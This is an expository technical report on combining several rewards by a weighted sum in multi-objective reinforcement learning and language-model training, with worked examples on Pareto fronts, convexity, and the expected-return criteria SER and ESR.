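# Linear scalarization: combining several rewards by a weighted sum in reinforcement learning and language-model training

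## Vector rewards, Pareto fronts and the weighted sum

Linear scalarization combines several objectives into one by multiplying each by a fixed weight and adding the results. It is common in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For example, a developer who wants a chatbot to give helpful answers without rambling can score each answer for helpfulness and brevity, then train the chatbot to maximize the weighted sum of the two scores. The mathematics comes from the theory of sequential decision-making.

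### One reward, then several

The standard model of such decisions is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a probability distribution over starting states. A policy is a rule the agent (whoever or whatever is choosing) uses to pick actions. Deterministic policies always take the same action in a given state, while stochastic policies may choose among actions at random. A policy is stationary if its choice depends only on the current state.

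The agent's return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

and the value of a policy is its expected return, meaning the average over everything that chance might do. A task that is sure to end after a limited number of steps can do without the discount.

Suppose a commuter cares about both time and money, as in an example from *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021). The state is the commuter's location and the traffic conditions, and the actions include driving on or waiting for the bus. The reward for each step is a vector instead of a single number, with one entry for each objective: minus the minutes and minus the euros used in that step. The rest of the model stays the same. Adding up the reward vectors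 over the journey gives a return vector, and averaging the return vectors over many days gives the policy's value vector.

Suppose the commuter has five policies to choose from, with these (invented) averages. The last three columns come into play further down.

| Policy | Minutes | Euros | Score, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Score, weights 0.25 and 0.75 | Score, weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
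| Car | 20 | 12 | −16 | −14 | −12.8 |
| Taxi | 25 | 20 | −22.5 | −21.25 | −20.5 |
| Train | 35 | 5 | −20 | −12.5 | −8 |
| Bus | 45 | 4 | −24.5 | −14.25 | −8.1 |
| Bicycle | 60 | 0 | −30 | −15 | −6 |

The taxi is slower and more expensive than the car, so nobody who cares only about time and money has a reason to take it. The car dominates the taxi, meaning that it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Neither the car nor the train dominates the other, because each is better on one objective. With a single reward, any two policies can be ranked or are tied, but value vectors give only a partial order, so some pairs stay unranked until someone says how much each objective matters.

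The Pareto front is the set of value vectors that are not dominated, meaning that no available policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. For the commuter, it consists of the car, the train, the bus and the bicycle. The front depends on which policies are available, so it can change if the commuter is allowed to randomize between options from day to day.

### The weighted sum and why it is convenient

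Linear scalarization ranks value vectors by a weighted sum. In the notation of Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, the scalarized value is

w · V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ

where V is the value vector and w the list of weights. By convention the weights sum to 1, which costs nothing, since dividing all of them by the same positive number leaves every ranking as it was. If all the weights are positive, a dominated policy can never come out on top: the policy that dominates it does at least as well in every term of the sum and better in one.

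The commuter's choice depends only on the ratio of the weights, which is an exchange rate between time and money. With weights of 0.25 on time and 0.75 on money, a minute is worth a third of a euro and the train is best. The car is best at a euro a minute, and the bicycle is best at about eleven cents. The train is best whenever a minute is worth between 20 and roughly 47 cents. The car, the train and the bicycle therefore form a convex coverage set, a set of policies that contains a best policy for every choice of weights. The bus is on the Pareto front but not in this set, because no weights make it the best of the five options.

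A weighted sum is the natural choice when there is a real exchange rate between the rewards. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mining company whose policies yield different amounts of several minerals. The weights are the prices per kilo, and the weighted sum is the revenue. But the method is popular at least as much because it is mathematically convenient.

The convenience comes from the fact that a weighted sum passes through addition and averaging. Say the train journey consists of a ten-minute walk that costs nothing and a 25-minute ride for €5. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75 the walk scores −2.5 and the ride −10, which makes −12.5, the same as the score of the whole journey in the table. The commuter can weight first and add afterwards, or the other way round. The same goes for averaging over days, and for discounting, so that

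w · E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] = E[w·r₁ + γ(w·r₂) + γ²(w·r₃) + …]

where E stands for the average over chance and each r is now a vector. The right-hand side is the value of an ordinary decision process with one reward, namely w·r at each step.

Most of the algorithms in reinforcement learning rest on the Bellman equation, which ties the value of a state to the values of the states that may follow it. For a stationary policy π it reads

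V(s) = Σₐ π(s,a) Σₛ′ T(s,a,s′) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

Here π(s,a) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, T(s,a,s′) is the probability of then landing in state s′, and R is the reward for that step. The value of a state is the expected reward from the next step plus the discounted expected value of the state that follows. The equation also holds when R and V are vectors. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) point out in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that multiplying the vector version by w gives the ordinary Bellman equation for the single reward w·R. Any algorithm for one reward will therefore run unchanged on the weighted sum.

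The theory for one reward also applies to the weighted sum. In a finite Markov decision process with discounted, additive returns, some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal, so someone who knows the weights and has linear preferences gains nothing from randomizing or remembering the past.

A utility function turns a vector into one number, and it can be applied at three points. Applying it to the average return gives the scalarized expected return (SER). Applying it to the return of each episode (one full run of the task, such as one journey) and then averaging gives the expected scalarized return (ESR). It can also be applied to the reward at every step. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, note that the same policy is optimal in all three cases if the utility function is linear. If it is nonlinear, the optimal policies can differ, and the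 ordinary Bellman equation may no longer apply.

This largely explains why the weighted sum is the default. In *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*, Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues observe that most algorithms that look for a single policy assume a weighted sum because it lets them use the best single-reward methods. The paper also calls the assumption "often too restrictive and unrealistic". The weighted sum's convenience for algorithms is not evidence that anyone's preferences are linear.

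### When one number is not enough

Some researchers hold that a single reward is always enough, usually citing Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which says that every goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a scalar reward. Roijers and colleagues accept that a problem with several objectives can often be reduced to a problem with one. They divide the reduction into two steps, first choosing a scalarization function and then constructing an ordinary decision process with additive returns, in which every policy's value equals its scalarized value in the original problem. They describe three situations in which one of these steps goes wrong.

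Conversion to a single reward is impossible when the weights are unknown during planning. One example is a public transport system that must limit both travel times and pollution, where the operator pays for pollution in credits whose market price changes daily. Travel time and pollution both have a price in money, so the utility is linear, but recomputing the whole plan every morning may take too long. It is better for the operator to compute in advance a set of policies that includes a best one for every possible price, then choose from it once the day's price is known.

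Scalarization is infeasible when nobody can state the weights. Suppose a new train line would make the system faster but block a beautiful view. One could try to price the view from nearby house prices, but Roijers and colleagues think this forces people to express their preferences in an unnatural way, and that weighing hypothetical trade-offs is much harder than choosing among real alternatives. The problem is worse for a committee whose members disagree. In this situation, called decision support, it helps to show people a set of policies with their value vectors, so they can choose one without writing down a formula.

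When the weights are known, the conversion is possible but may still be undesirable because the scalarization function is nonlinear. The scalarized rewards are then not additive over time, so standard methods do not apply. Including the agent's history in the state can restore additivity, but it adds so many states that the problem may become intractable.

Only this last situation is a reason to object to the weighted sum itself. Unknown weights and decision support are compatible with linear preferences, and are reasons to object to fixing the weights before training. The two objections are often confused, but the first calls for a different utility function and the second for a set of policies instead of one.

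Hayes and colleagues add three more situations, in which the system learns the user's preferences along the way, the preferences change over time, or the user revises them after seeing the result. In their example of the third, a city trains a traffic controller with total pollution as one objective, finds that the air around a school has become bad, and has to split the objective in two. They also note that keeping the separate values is useful even when the system acts on their sum, because they can explain a decision in terms a person can dispute. If a household robot smashes a vase, a single value function can show only that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. Separate value functions could show that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point.

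### Training a language model on a reward

A language model fits the same scheme. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the model is a stochastic policy because it samples its responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally train the language model to get high scores from the reward model.

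The reward model is a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. People compare pairs of responses, and training adjusts the network until the preferred response tends to get the higher score. The score approximates what people want, and Lambert warns that a model can be optimized too far against it.

For this reason developers keep a frozen copy of the model from which training starts, the reference model, and charge the new model for drifting away from it. The charge is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training then maximizes

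average reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference model)

where the coefficient β sets how much drift costs. This is already a weighted sum of a kind, even with only one reward model, though the penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities and so is not a fixed reward like the others.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the most widely used algorithm for this in RLHF, according to *StatLLaMA* (2026), a paper on a language model for statistics. A value network predicts the reward, and the advantage is the actual reward minus this prediction. PPO makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and it limits how much each update can change the model.

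Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use a value network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, so a response's advantage is its reward minus that average. The usual version also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response depends on the difference between the two responses' rewards. A term that would be intractable to compute then cancels out, and the language model's own probabilities can replace the reward (*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025).

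PPO and GRPO, like any single-reward algorithm, can train on a weighted sum of scores from several reward models. Standard DPO has no separate score to weight, so combining objectives requires another method.

In this report, "weights" are the few coefficients on the objectives, one for each. They determine what the training aims at, and in the basic method a developer chooses them beforehand and keeps them fixed. Many papers also use "weights" for the trained numbers inside a neural network, which this report calls parameters. A large model has billions of parameters, and training changes them at every update. In papers on combining trained models, "weight averaging" means averaging parameters, which need not involve rewards.

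### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument that a weighted sum is right, and not just convenient, comes from ethics. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how to combine the good of several people. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) restates it. The theorem assumes that each person's evaluation of uncertain prospects, and the overall moral evaluation, satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. It also assumes that if a prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone (Ex-Ante Pareto). It follows that the overall evaluation is a weighted sum of the individual utilities.

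Reward models used in place of the people need not meet either assumption. Harsanyi's utilities measure attitudes to risk: an outcome's utility is halfway between those of two others if the person is indifferent between that outcome and a coin flip between the other two. The scores of a reward model fitted to pairwise comparisons instead reflect roughly how reliably people prefer one response to another, and training does not check them against choices between gambles. Ex-Ante Pareto is also doubtful, because reward models are proxies and can share a fault. If two of them both score long answers higher, both can rank a worse response above a better one.

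## Which policies a weighted sum can find

In the commuter example, the bus is on the Pareto front, but no weights make it the best option. The usual warning about linear scalarization is that it cannot find a policy that, like the bus, lies in a dent in the front. This is true if the policy has to be deterministic. If the policy may randomize and the user cares about average returns (the SER criterion), the front has no dents, but the weighted sum has other problems.

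### An example with two states

Lu and colleagues illustrate their results with a small decision process that has two objectives, two actions and two states, here called X and Y. In X, the first action earns a reward of (1, 5) and the second earns (5, 1). In Y, the first action earns (10, 1) and the second earns (5, 2). Whatever the agent does, it is equally likely to be in X or Y at the next step. The discount factor is 0.5, and the process never ends.

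Because the actions do not affect where the agent goes next, the value vectors are easy to work out. Let r(X) and r(Y) be the average rewards that a policy earns per visit to each state. The Bellman equation gives

V(X) = r(X) + 0.5 × [V(X) + V(Y)] / 2

V(Y) = r(Y) + 0.5 × [V(X) + V(Y)] / 2

Adding the two lines gives V(X) + V(Y) = 2[r(X) + r(Y)]. Putting this back into the first line gives

V(X) = 1.5 r(X) + 0.5 r(Y)

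Two actions in each of two states give four deterministic stationary policies. The table shows their value vectors for an agent that starts in X.

| Policy | Action in X | Action in Y | Value vector from X | Best when the first weight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | second | 1.5 × (1, 5) + 0.5 × (5, 2) = (4, 8.5) | below 1/6 |
| B | first | first | 1.5 × (1, 5) + 0.5 × (10, 1) = (6.5, 8) | between 1/6 and 1/2 |
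| C | second | first | 1.5 × (5, 1) + 0.5 × (10, 1) = (12.5, 2) | above 1/2 |
| D | second | second | 1.5 × (5, 1) + 0.5 × (5, 2) = (10, 2.5) | never |

None of the four policies dominates another. D is better than C on the second objective and better than A and B on the first, so if these are the only policies available, D is on the Pareto front.

To see which policy wins, put a weight of w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second. The scores are then

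- A: 8.5 − 4.5w
- B: 8 − 1.5w
- C: 2 + 10.5w
- D: 2.5 + 7.5w

A and B tie at w = 1/6, and B and C tie at w = 1/2. D beats C only if w is below 1/6, and it beats B only if w is above 11/18, or about 0.61. No w satisfies both conditions, so D never has the highest weighted sum. With equal weights, for example, D scores 6.25 while B and C both score 7.25. A, B and C form a convex coverage set, and D is in the same position as the bus.

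Whether D is on the front also depends on where the agent starts. From Y, a policy's value is 0.5 r(X) + 1.5 r(Y), which is (10, 3.5) for D and (15.5, 4) for B, so B dominates D. The best policy still changes at weights 1/6 and 1/2, because fixing the weights gives a single reward, which has a policy that is optimal from every starting state.

### Letting the policy randomize

Now suppose that the agent always takes the first action in Y, as B and C do, but randomizes in X, taking the first action with probability 5/12 and the second with probability 7/12. Its average reward in X is then (10/3, 8/3), and its value vector from X is

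1.5 × (10/3, 8/3) + 0.5 × (10, 1) = (10, 4.5)

This policy dominates D, which has the same value on the first objective and only 2.5 on the second. Any probability from 1/12 to 5/12 gives a policy that dominates D. So D is on the Pareto front of the deterministic policies, but not on the front of all stationary policies.

The same is true of the bus. A commuter who cycles on one randomly chosen day out of five and takes the train on the other four spends an average of 40 minutes and €4 a day. The bus also costs €4 but takes 45 minutes.

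The agent can randomize by drawing a new action every time it visits X, as above, or by drawing a deterministic policy once at the start and sticking to it. Roijers and colleagues call the second kind a mixture policy. Following B with probability 5/12 and C with probability 7/12 also gives an average return of (10, 4.5), but the returns of single episodes are distributed differently, which matters to someone who applies a nonlinear utility to each episode.

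Only policies that are neighbors on the front should be mixed. An equal mixture of A and C gives (8.25, 5.25), whereas a suitable mixture of B and C gives (8.25, 6.25), which has the same first reward and a higher second reward.

A user with linear preferences still gains nothing from randomizing, because the policy with value (10, 4.5) scores 7.25 at equal weights, the same as B and C, and at any other weights it scores lower than one of them. Randomizing helps only people whose utility is nonlinear, such as someone who needs at least 10 on the first objective and wants as much as possible of the second.

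### Why the value vectors form a convex set

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. Lu and colleagues prove in Proposition 3 that the value vectors of stationary stochastic policies form a convex set in any finite process with discounted rewards, whether the agent starts in a particular state or draws its starting state from a fixed distribution. The shorter of their two proofs uses occupancy measures.

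A policy's occupancy measure records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

d(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ × P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t)

The sum starts at t = 0, and the factor 1 − γ makes all the entries add up to 1. The value vector is then a weighted total of the rewards:

V = 1/(1 − γ) × Σₛ,ₐ d(s,a) R(s,a)

In the two-state example, an agent that starts in X has an occupancy of 0.75 for X and 0.25 for Y under every policy. Multiplying these by 1/(1 − γ), which is 2, gives the factors of 1.5 and 0.5 from before.

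It remains to show that the occupancy measures themselves form a convex set. The entries of an occupancy measure are nonnegative, and they have to balance: the occupancy of a state must equal what comes from starting there plus what flows in from other states. In symbols, for every state s′,

Σₐ d(s′,a) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ d(s,a) T(s,a,s′)

where μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. These equations are linear, so the average of two solutions is also a solution. And every solution belongs to some stationary policy, namely the one that takes action a in state s with probability d(s,a) divided by the total occupancy of s. (In a state that the agent never visits, any action will do.) So for any two policies there is a third whose occupancy measure is halfway between theirs, and its value vector must be halfway too.

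This third policy usually does not average the action probabilities of the other two. Suppose one policy always goes left in some state and the other always goes right, and the first visits that state three times as often. The third policy must then go left there with probability 3/4. Averaging the action probabilities does work in the two-state example, because every policy visits the states equally often.

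Convexity matters for weights because, through any boundary point of a convex set, one can draw a straight line (a plane with three objectives) that leaves the whole set on one side. If the point is on the Pareto front, one can choose the line so that the direction perpendicular to it has no negative entries. With those entries as weights, the point gets the highest score. Every Pareto optimal policy is therefore optimal for some nonnegative weights that are not all zero, which is the second half of Proposition 4. The first half is the converse for strictly positive weights, that any policy optimal for such weights is Pareto optimal.

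*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves a sharper version for tasks of fixed length. The value vectors of stochastic policies in these tasks form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, so strictly positive weights are enough to reach every Pareto optimal policy. Weights of zero can let in policies that are only weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy beats them on every objective at once. For example, with all the weight on the first objective, an option worth (0.8, 0.2) ties with one worth (0.8, 0.7), which dominates it.

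Lu and colleagues present their result as a correction. They write, citing Roijers and colleagues among others, that for more than a decade researchers believed that the value vectors of stationary policies form an irregular shape. They say this belief is the main reason people think linear scalarization cannot find every Pareto optimal policy.

The claim that linear scalarization misses parts of the Pareto front needs correcting when it doesn't specify the kind of policy, but the results behind this correction are not new. Kallenberg proved in 1983 that the set of occupancy measures is convex, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. Feinberg and Shwartz showed in 1995 that the value vectors form a convex set if policies may change over time. The 2013 survey by Roijers and colleagues already states that if stochastic policies are allowed, mixing the policies in a convex coverage set is enough to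 match or dominate every other policy.

The proof also assumes that every stationary stochastic policy is available. A neural network of limited size cannot represent all of them, so the result may not hold for language models.

### Improving one state at a time

The two-state example also shows why algorithms that compare value vectors directly can get stuck. The policy that chooses each action with probability 0.5 in both states has value (8.25, 5.25) from X, which is well inside the set of achievable vectors. Changing the probabilities in only one state, whether X or Y, improves one objective and worsens the other. An algorithm that changes one state at a time and only accepts changes that improve both objectives would therefore stop at this policy, even though raising the probability of the first action to 0.6 in X and to 1 in Y gives (8.9, 5.6), which is better on both.

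A weighted sum avoids this problem because it combines the rewards into one, and with a single reward, any policy that is not optimal can be improved by changing what it does in one state. In this respect, linear scalarization is more reliable than a search based on dominance.

For an agent that starts in Y, however, the same change lowers the second objective from 3.75 to 3.2. Lu and colleagues show that no small change to the coin-tossing policy improves both objectives from both states. If "Pareto optimal" means that no other policy is at least as good from every state and better from at least one, the coin-tossing policy qualifies, even though an agent starting in X could do better on both objectives. Propositions 3 and 4 instead define Pareto optimality for a fixed starting state or distribution of starting states. The two definitions become equivalent as the discount factor approaches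 1, provided the process is ergodic (roughly, the agent keeps returning to every state whatever its policy).

### Corners, jumps and ties

By Proposition 4, suitable weights exist for every policy on the front, but a developer may still be unable to get the policy they want by choosing weights. In the two-state example, the front consists of the line segments from A to B and from B to C. A weight below 1/6 on the first objective gives A, a weight between 1/6 and 1/2 gives B, and a weight above 1/2 gives C. Almost all choices of weights therefore lead to one of the three deterministic policies at the corners, even though almost all Pareto optimal policies are stochastic.

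A small change in the weights can also change the outcome abruptly. Raising the first weight from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the best policy from B to C, which raises the first objective from 6.5 to 12.5 and lowers the second from 8 to 2. A learning algorithm only has estimates of these values, so near a tie, a small estimation error can cause the same switch. Lu and colleagues blame this sensitivity for the unstable training of algorithms that try to learn the best policy for every choice of weights.

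At a weight of exactly 1/2, every policy on the line from B to C scores 7.25. A developer who wants (10, 4.5) has the right weights here, but the algorithm may return any of the tied policies. Qiu and colleagues make the same point with two options worth (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). At equal weights, every mixture of the two scores 0.5, and at any other weights, one of the pure options scores highest. They prefer Chebyshev scalarization, which scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, because different weights then select different mixtures.

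With more objectives, randomly drawn weights still practically always lead to a corner of the front, even when many are sampled. For three objectives with weights that sum to 1, the possible weights form a triangle. Each corner of the front is typically optimal on a whole region of this triangle, each edge only along a line, and each flat face only at a single point.

Nor is it enough to know the corners. With two objectives one can simply connect neighboring corners by straight lines, but with three or more one also has to find out which corners belong to the same face. Li, Ju and Shroff (2025), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, use the geometry to do this. They show that, apart from exceptional combinations of rewards and transition probabilities, the policies at neighboring corners differ in only one state, provided that every state has some chance of being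 the starting state. (In the two-state example, A and B differ only in Y, and B and C only in X.)

The algorithm first combines the rewards using any positive weights and solves the resulting single-reward problem, which gives one corner of the front. It then checks the policies that differ from that corner's policy in a single state, works out which faces of the front meet at the corner, and moves on to the other corners of those faces. It takes one round per corner of the front. The method works only when the rewards and transition probabilities are known, so it is a way to plan in small processes, not to train a large network.

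### Adding a concave term

Lu and colleagues propose to round off the front instead. They add the same bonus to every objective at every step, so that the reward becomes

R(s,a) + α f(π(s))

where π(s) is the policy's probability distribution over actions in state s, f is a strongly concave function of that distribution, and α sets the size of the bonus. Strong concavity means that a blend of two distributions earns clearly more than the average of what the two earn separately. The usual choice for f is the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero for a deterministic policy and largest when all actions are equally likely.

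With the bonus, the flat stretches of the front become curved and its corners disappear. By Proposition 5, each choice of positive weights then has exactly one best value vector, which changes continuously with the weights, and every point on the new front is best for some weights.

In the two-state example one can calculate the effect exactly. In X, the first action has a weighted reward of 5 − 4w and the second has 1 + 4w, a difference of 4 − 8w. In Y the difference is 6w − 1. With an entropy bonus, the best policy takes the first action with probability

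1 / (1 + e^(−(4 − 8w)/α)) in X

1 / (1 + e^(−(6w − 1)/α)) in Y

As α shrinks to zero, these become abrupt switches at w = 1/2 and w = 1/6, the two weights found before. With α = 0.5, a first weight of about 0.521 gives a probability of 5/12 in X and 0.986 in Y. Excluding the bonus, the value vector is about (9.97, 4.51), close to the (10, 4.5) that no weights could reliably produce before.

A larger bonus makes the policy change more gradually with the weights, but it also makes the policy randomize where it should not. With α = 0.1, the probability in X still drops rather suddenly, from 0.9 to 0.1 as the first weight goes from about 0.47 to 0.53. With α = 0.5, the same drop takes place between about 0.36 and 0.64. But at α = 0.5 and a first weight of 1/3, the policy's value is about (6.59, 7.67), while without the bonus a policy with the same first value could reach 7.91 on the second objective.

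The KL penalty in RLHF is also concave in the policy's probabilities, but it favors behavior close to the reference model's rather than randomness itself.

The algorithm built on this idea is concave-augmented Pareto Q-learning (CAPQL). It trains one policy network and one value network for all weights, with the weights as an additional input. At each training step, it samples weights and updates the networks as in soft actor-critic, a standard single-reward algorithm that also uses an entropy bonus.

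Lu and colleagues first ran CAPQL on the two-state example, alongside MOQ, an earlier method that is essentially CAPQL without the bonus. MOQ's estimates fluctuated around the corners and showed a smooth transition between A and B where there should have been a jump. With CAPQL, most of the fluctuations were gone at α = 0.1, and at α = 0.5 the estimates matched the rounded front almost perfectly. With a bonus that large, however, the rounded front differs visibly from the original.

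The main experiments used four simulated robots (Hopper, Walker2D, HalfCheetah and Humanoid) and split the usual reward into two to four objectives, such as moving forward and saving energy. The researchers trained each method with five random seeds and tested it on ten randomly drawn sets of weights. CAPQL reached higher average weighted returns than the other methods on all four robots and learned faster. Its results also varied much less between seeds than those of the strongest alternative, a version of envelope Q-learning adapted to continuous actions.

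That competitor is the fairest comparison, because the other two methods could choose from only a few values for each joint (five, or two for the humanoid) and used a much smaller memory of past experience. The test measured weighted returns, so it shows that the bonus makes training more stable but not that CAPQL covers the stochastic parts of the front on these robots.

The bonus also needs tuning. Its size ranged from 0.005 for the humanoid to 0.2 for the hopper. On the hopper, larger values made training faster and steadier, but final performance fell at 0.8.

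### When the policy has to be deterministic

Randomizing is sometimes unacceptable. Roijers and colleagues give the example of choosing a patient's treatment, where flipping a coin may be inappropriate. In another of their examples, a mining company can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner prefers the third site because it partly satisfies clients who want different minerals, but if the site is poor enough, no weights select it. Flipping a coin between the first two sites may yield more of both minerals on average, but each time one group of clients gets nothing.

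A deterministic policy can sometimes mix actions by using memory instead of randomness. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from White (1982) with one state and three actions, which earn rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). If the policy must take the same action every time, all three actions are Pareto optimal. But alternating between the first two dominates always taking the third when the discount factor is above 0.5. At 0.9, alternating is worth about (15.8, 14.2), and always taking the third action is worth (10, 10). A policy cannot alternate when the decision is made only once.

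The survey concludes that the full Pareto front is needed only if the policy has to be deterministic and the utility may be nonlinear. If the utility is linear, or if stochastic policies are allowed, a convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies is enough. Throughout the survey, utility means a function of the average return.

Many algorithms return deterministic policies even when they aren't required. One is Q-learning, which estimates the return from taking each action in each state and then picks the action with the highest estimate. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) tests a version that keeps a separate estimate for each objective and combines them with either a weighted sum or Chebyshev scalarization. The paper compares this version with Pareto Q-learning, which uses no weights and learns a set of undominated policies in one run.

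The first test was Deep Sea Treasure, a game in which a submarine looks for treasure and receives a penalty of 1 for every step. Deeper treasures are worth more but take longer to reach. This version has ten Pareto optimal solutions for deterministic policies, and its Pareto front is not convex. The scalarized methods were trained separately with 11 sets of weights, in increments of 0.1, for 400,000 steps each. The whole experiment was repeated with 10 random seeds.

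| Method | Solutions found (out of 10) | Hypervolume | Distance from the true front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 | 4.123 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 | 3.611 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 | 0.137 |
| True front | 10 | 801.84 | 0 |

The weighted sum found only the two extremes, the shallowest treasure at (1, −1) and the deepest at (18.61, −8.64). The first number is the discounted treasure and the second is the discounted penalty. The two extremes tie when treasure has a weight of about 0.30. More weights would not have helped, because at every weight the treasures in between score lower than at least one of the extremes. The Chebyshev result is less clear-cut. In theory that method can reach solutions in a dent, so its failures come from the choice of weights or from the way it learns.

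Hypervolume is the size of the region that the solutions dominate, measured from a fixed bad reference point. The missing solutions hardly lower it. The weighted sum gets 97% of the best possible score with a fifth of the solutions, because the reference point, (0, −50), is so far away that the deepest treasure alone adds about 770 to the hypervolume.

For a user who cares about averages and accepts randomness, a mix of the two solutions that the weighted sum found is better than the solutions it missed. One of the missed solutions, a treasure between the shallowest and the deepest, has a value of (6.78, −7.46). A submarine that goes for the deepest treasure in a random third of its episodes and for the shallowest in the rest averages about (6.87, −3.55), which is slightly more treasure for less than half the penalty.

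The second test was Four-Room, in which an agent collects three kinds of objects in a building with four rooms. The true front is unknown, and Pareto Q-learning could not handle the number of states. The test used three objectives and 64 sets of weights, with 800,000 steps each. In the paper's results table, the weighted sum did better than Chebyshev scalarization, with 12 solutions against 9 and a hypervolume of 71.38 against 49. The paper's text gives 14 and 11 solutions instead.

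Shah and Jeewa criticize scalarization because 64 training runs produced so few different solutions. This is expected of a weighted sum, since each corner of the front is optimal for a range of weights. They also found that both methods discovered solutions during training and later lost them, which they suspect comes from a bias toward certain regions of the front. For the weighted sum, another possible cause is jumps between policies whose weighted sums are nearly tied, but the experiment was not designed to distinguish between the two causes.

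## Nonlinear utility of the average return and of single episodes

A submarine that goes for the deepest treasure in a random third of its episodes does well on average, but most of its episodes bring back very little. That may satisfy a user who judges policies by SER, the utility of the average return, but not one who judges them by ESR, the average utility of single episodes. With a nonlinear utility function, the choice between SER and ESR can reverse the ranking of two policies.

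### Averaging before or after

If G is the return vector of one episode and u is the utility function, the two criteria are

SER = u(E[G])

ESR = E[u(G)]

Under the utility u(x, y) = min(x, y), a person is only as well off as the worse of two objectives allows. The table compares a gamble with a guaranteed outcome.

| Option | Average return | SER | ESR | Weighted sum, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
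| Even gamble between (10, 0) and (0, 10) | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Sure (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The gamble is better under SER, and the sure thing is better under ESR. A weighted sum gives the same score under both, as Dornheim (2022) notes in *gTLO*. ESR is never higher than SER for a concave utility, such as the minimum, and never lower for a convex one. For example, with the convex utility max(x, y), the gamble has an SER of 5 and an ESR of 10.

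Under ESR, randomizing no longer helps. If the agent draws one of several policies at the start of each episode, the ESR of the mixture is the average of their ESRs, so it cannot exceed the best of them. The argument that stochastic policies fill the dents in the Pareto front therefore applies only if the user cares about average returns.

*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three actions and the utility log x + log y. Returns of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) reproduce the paper's scores. A weighted sum always selects the first or third action, because the middle one lies in a dent in the Pareto front. Under SER, the best policy is a coin flip between the first and third actions, which averages (5, 5) and scores log 25. Under ESR, any mixture of those two scores only log 9, so the best choice is the middle action, which scores log 16.

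### Which decisions call for which criterion

SER suits a policy that runs many times for someone who cares about the totals. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a company that processes many videos every day and wants good average power use, throughput and latency. Similarly, driving may be the fastest way to commute overall, even if an accident occasionally makes the trip much slower.

ESR suits decisions where a single outcome matters. A patient goes through a treatment once and has to live with the result, even if the average over all patients is good. Chouaki and colleagues give other examples, including rescue robots that are deployed only once, government budgets that cannot be recovered once spent, and the choice of a climate policy.

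Some decisions need more than one criterion. A company may want short average waiting times to keep costs down, but a few customers who wait very long can damage its reputation. Mertens and colleagues give an example in which three workers share three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. A worker's daily dose is the task's toxicity (70, 25 or 10) multiplied by (1 − the worker's skill), plus noise, where skill is 0.75, 0.6 or 0.2. High doses can do harm within a day, over a month, or on average over many months. The example uses S-shaped utility functions with thresholds of 25 a day and 400 a month.

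If the most skilled worker always takes the most toxic task, that worker's dose is about 17.5 a day, which is safe by the daily standard but adds up to 525 a month. The algorithm that applied utility to each day learned to keep workers on the tasks that matched their skill. The ESR algorithm rotated the workers and kept all three near 400 a month. The SER algorithm protected the two more skilled workers but left the third worse off, and a search that multiplied the daily, monthly and long-run utilities did so even more. The paper concludes that the company needs more staff or better protection, which an employer looking at only one timescale might miss.

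The example supports the point that harm can occur on several timescales, but the experiment is weak evidence about which policies are best under each criterion. With the paper's monthly utility function, giving the least skilled worker the most toxic task every day scores about 1.9 out of 3 under ESR too, while keeping everyone at 400 scores about 1.5. The ESR algorithm therefore seems to have missed a policy that scores higher under ESR, so some of the differences may come from the algorithms rather than the criteria.

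### Why the Bellman equation fails

Suppose the agent first receives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability and ends up in the same state either way. There it chooses (4, 0) or (0, 4) as its second reward, and the episode ends.

With a weighted sum, the agent can ignore the rewards it has already collected, because they add the same amount to the score of each action. The Bellman equation can therefore give each state a value that depends only on future rewards.

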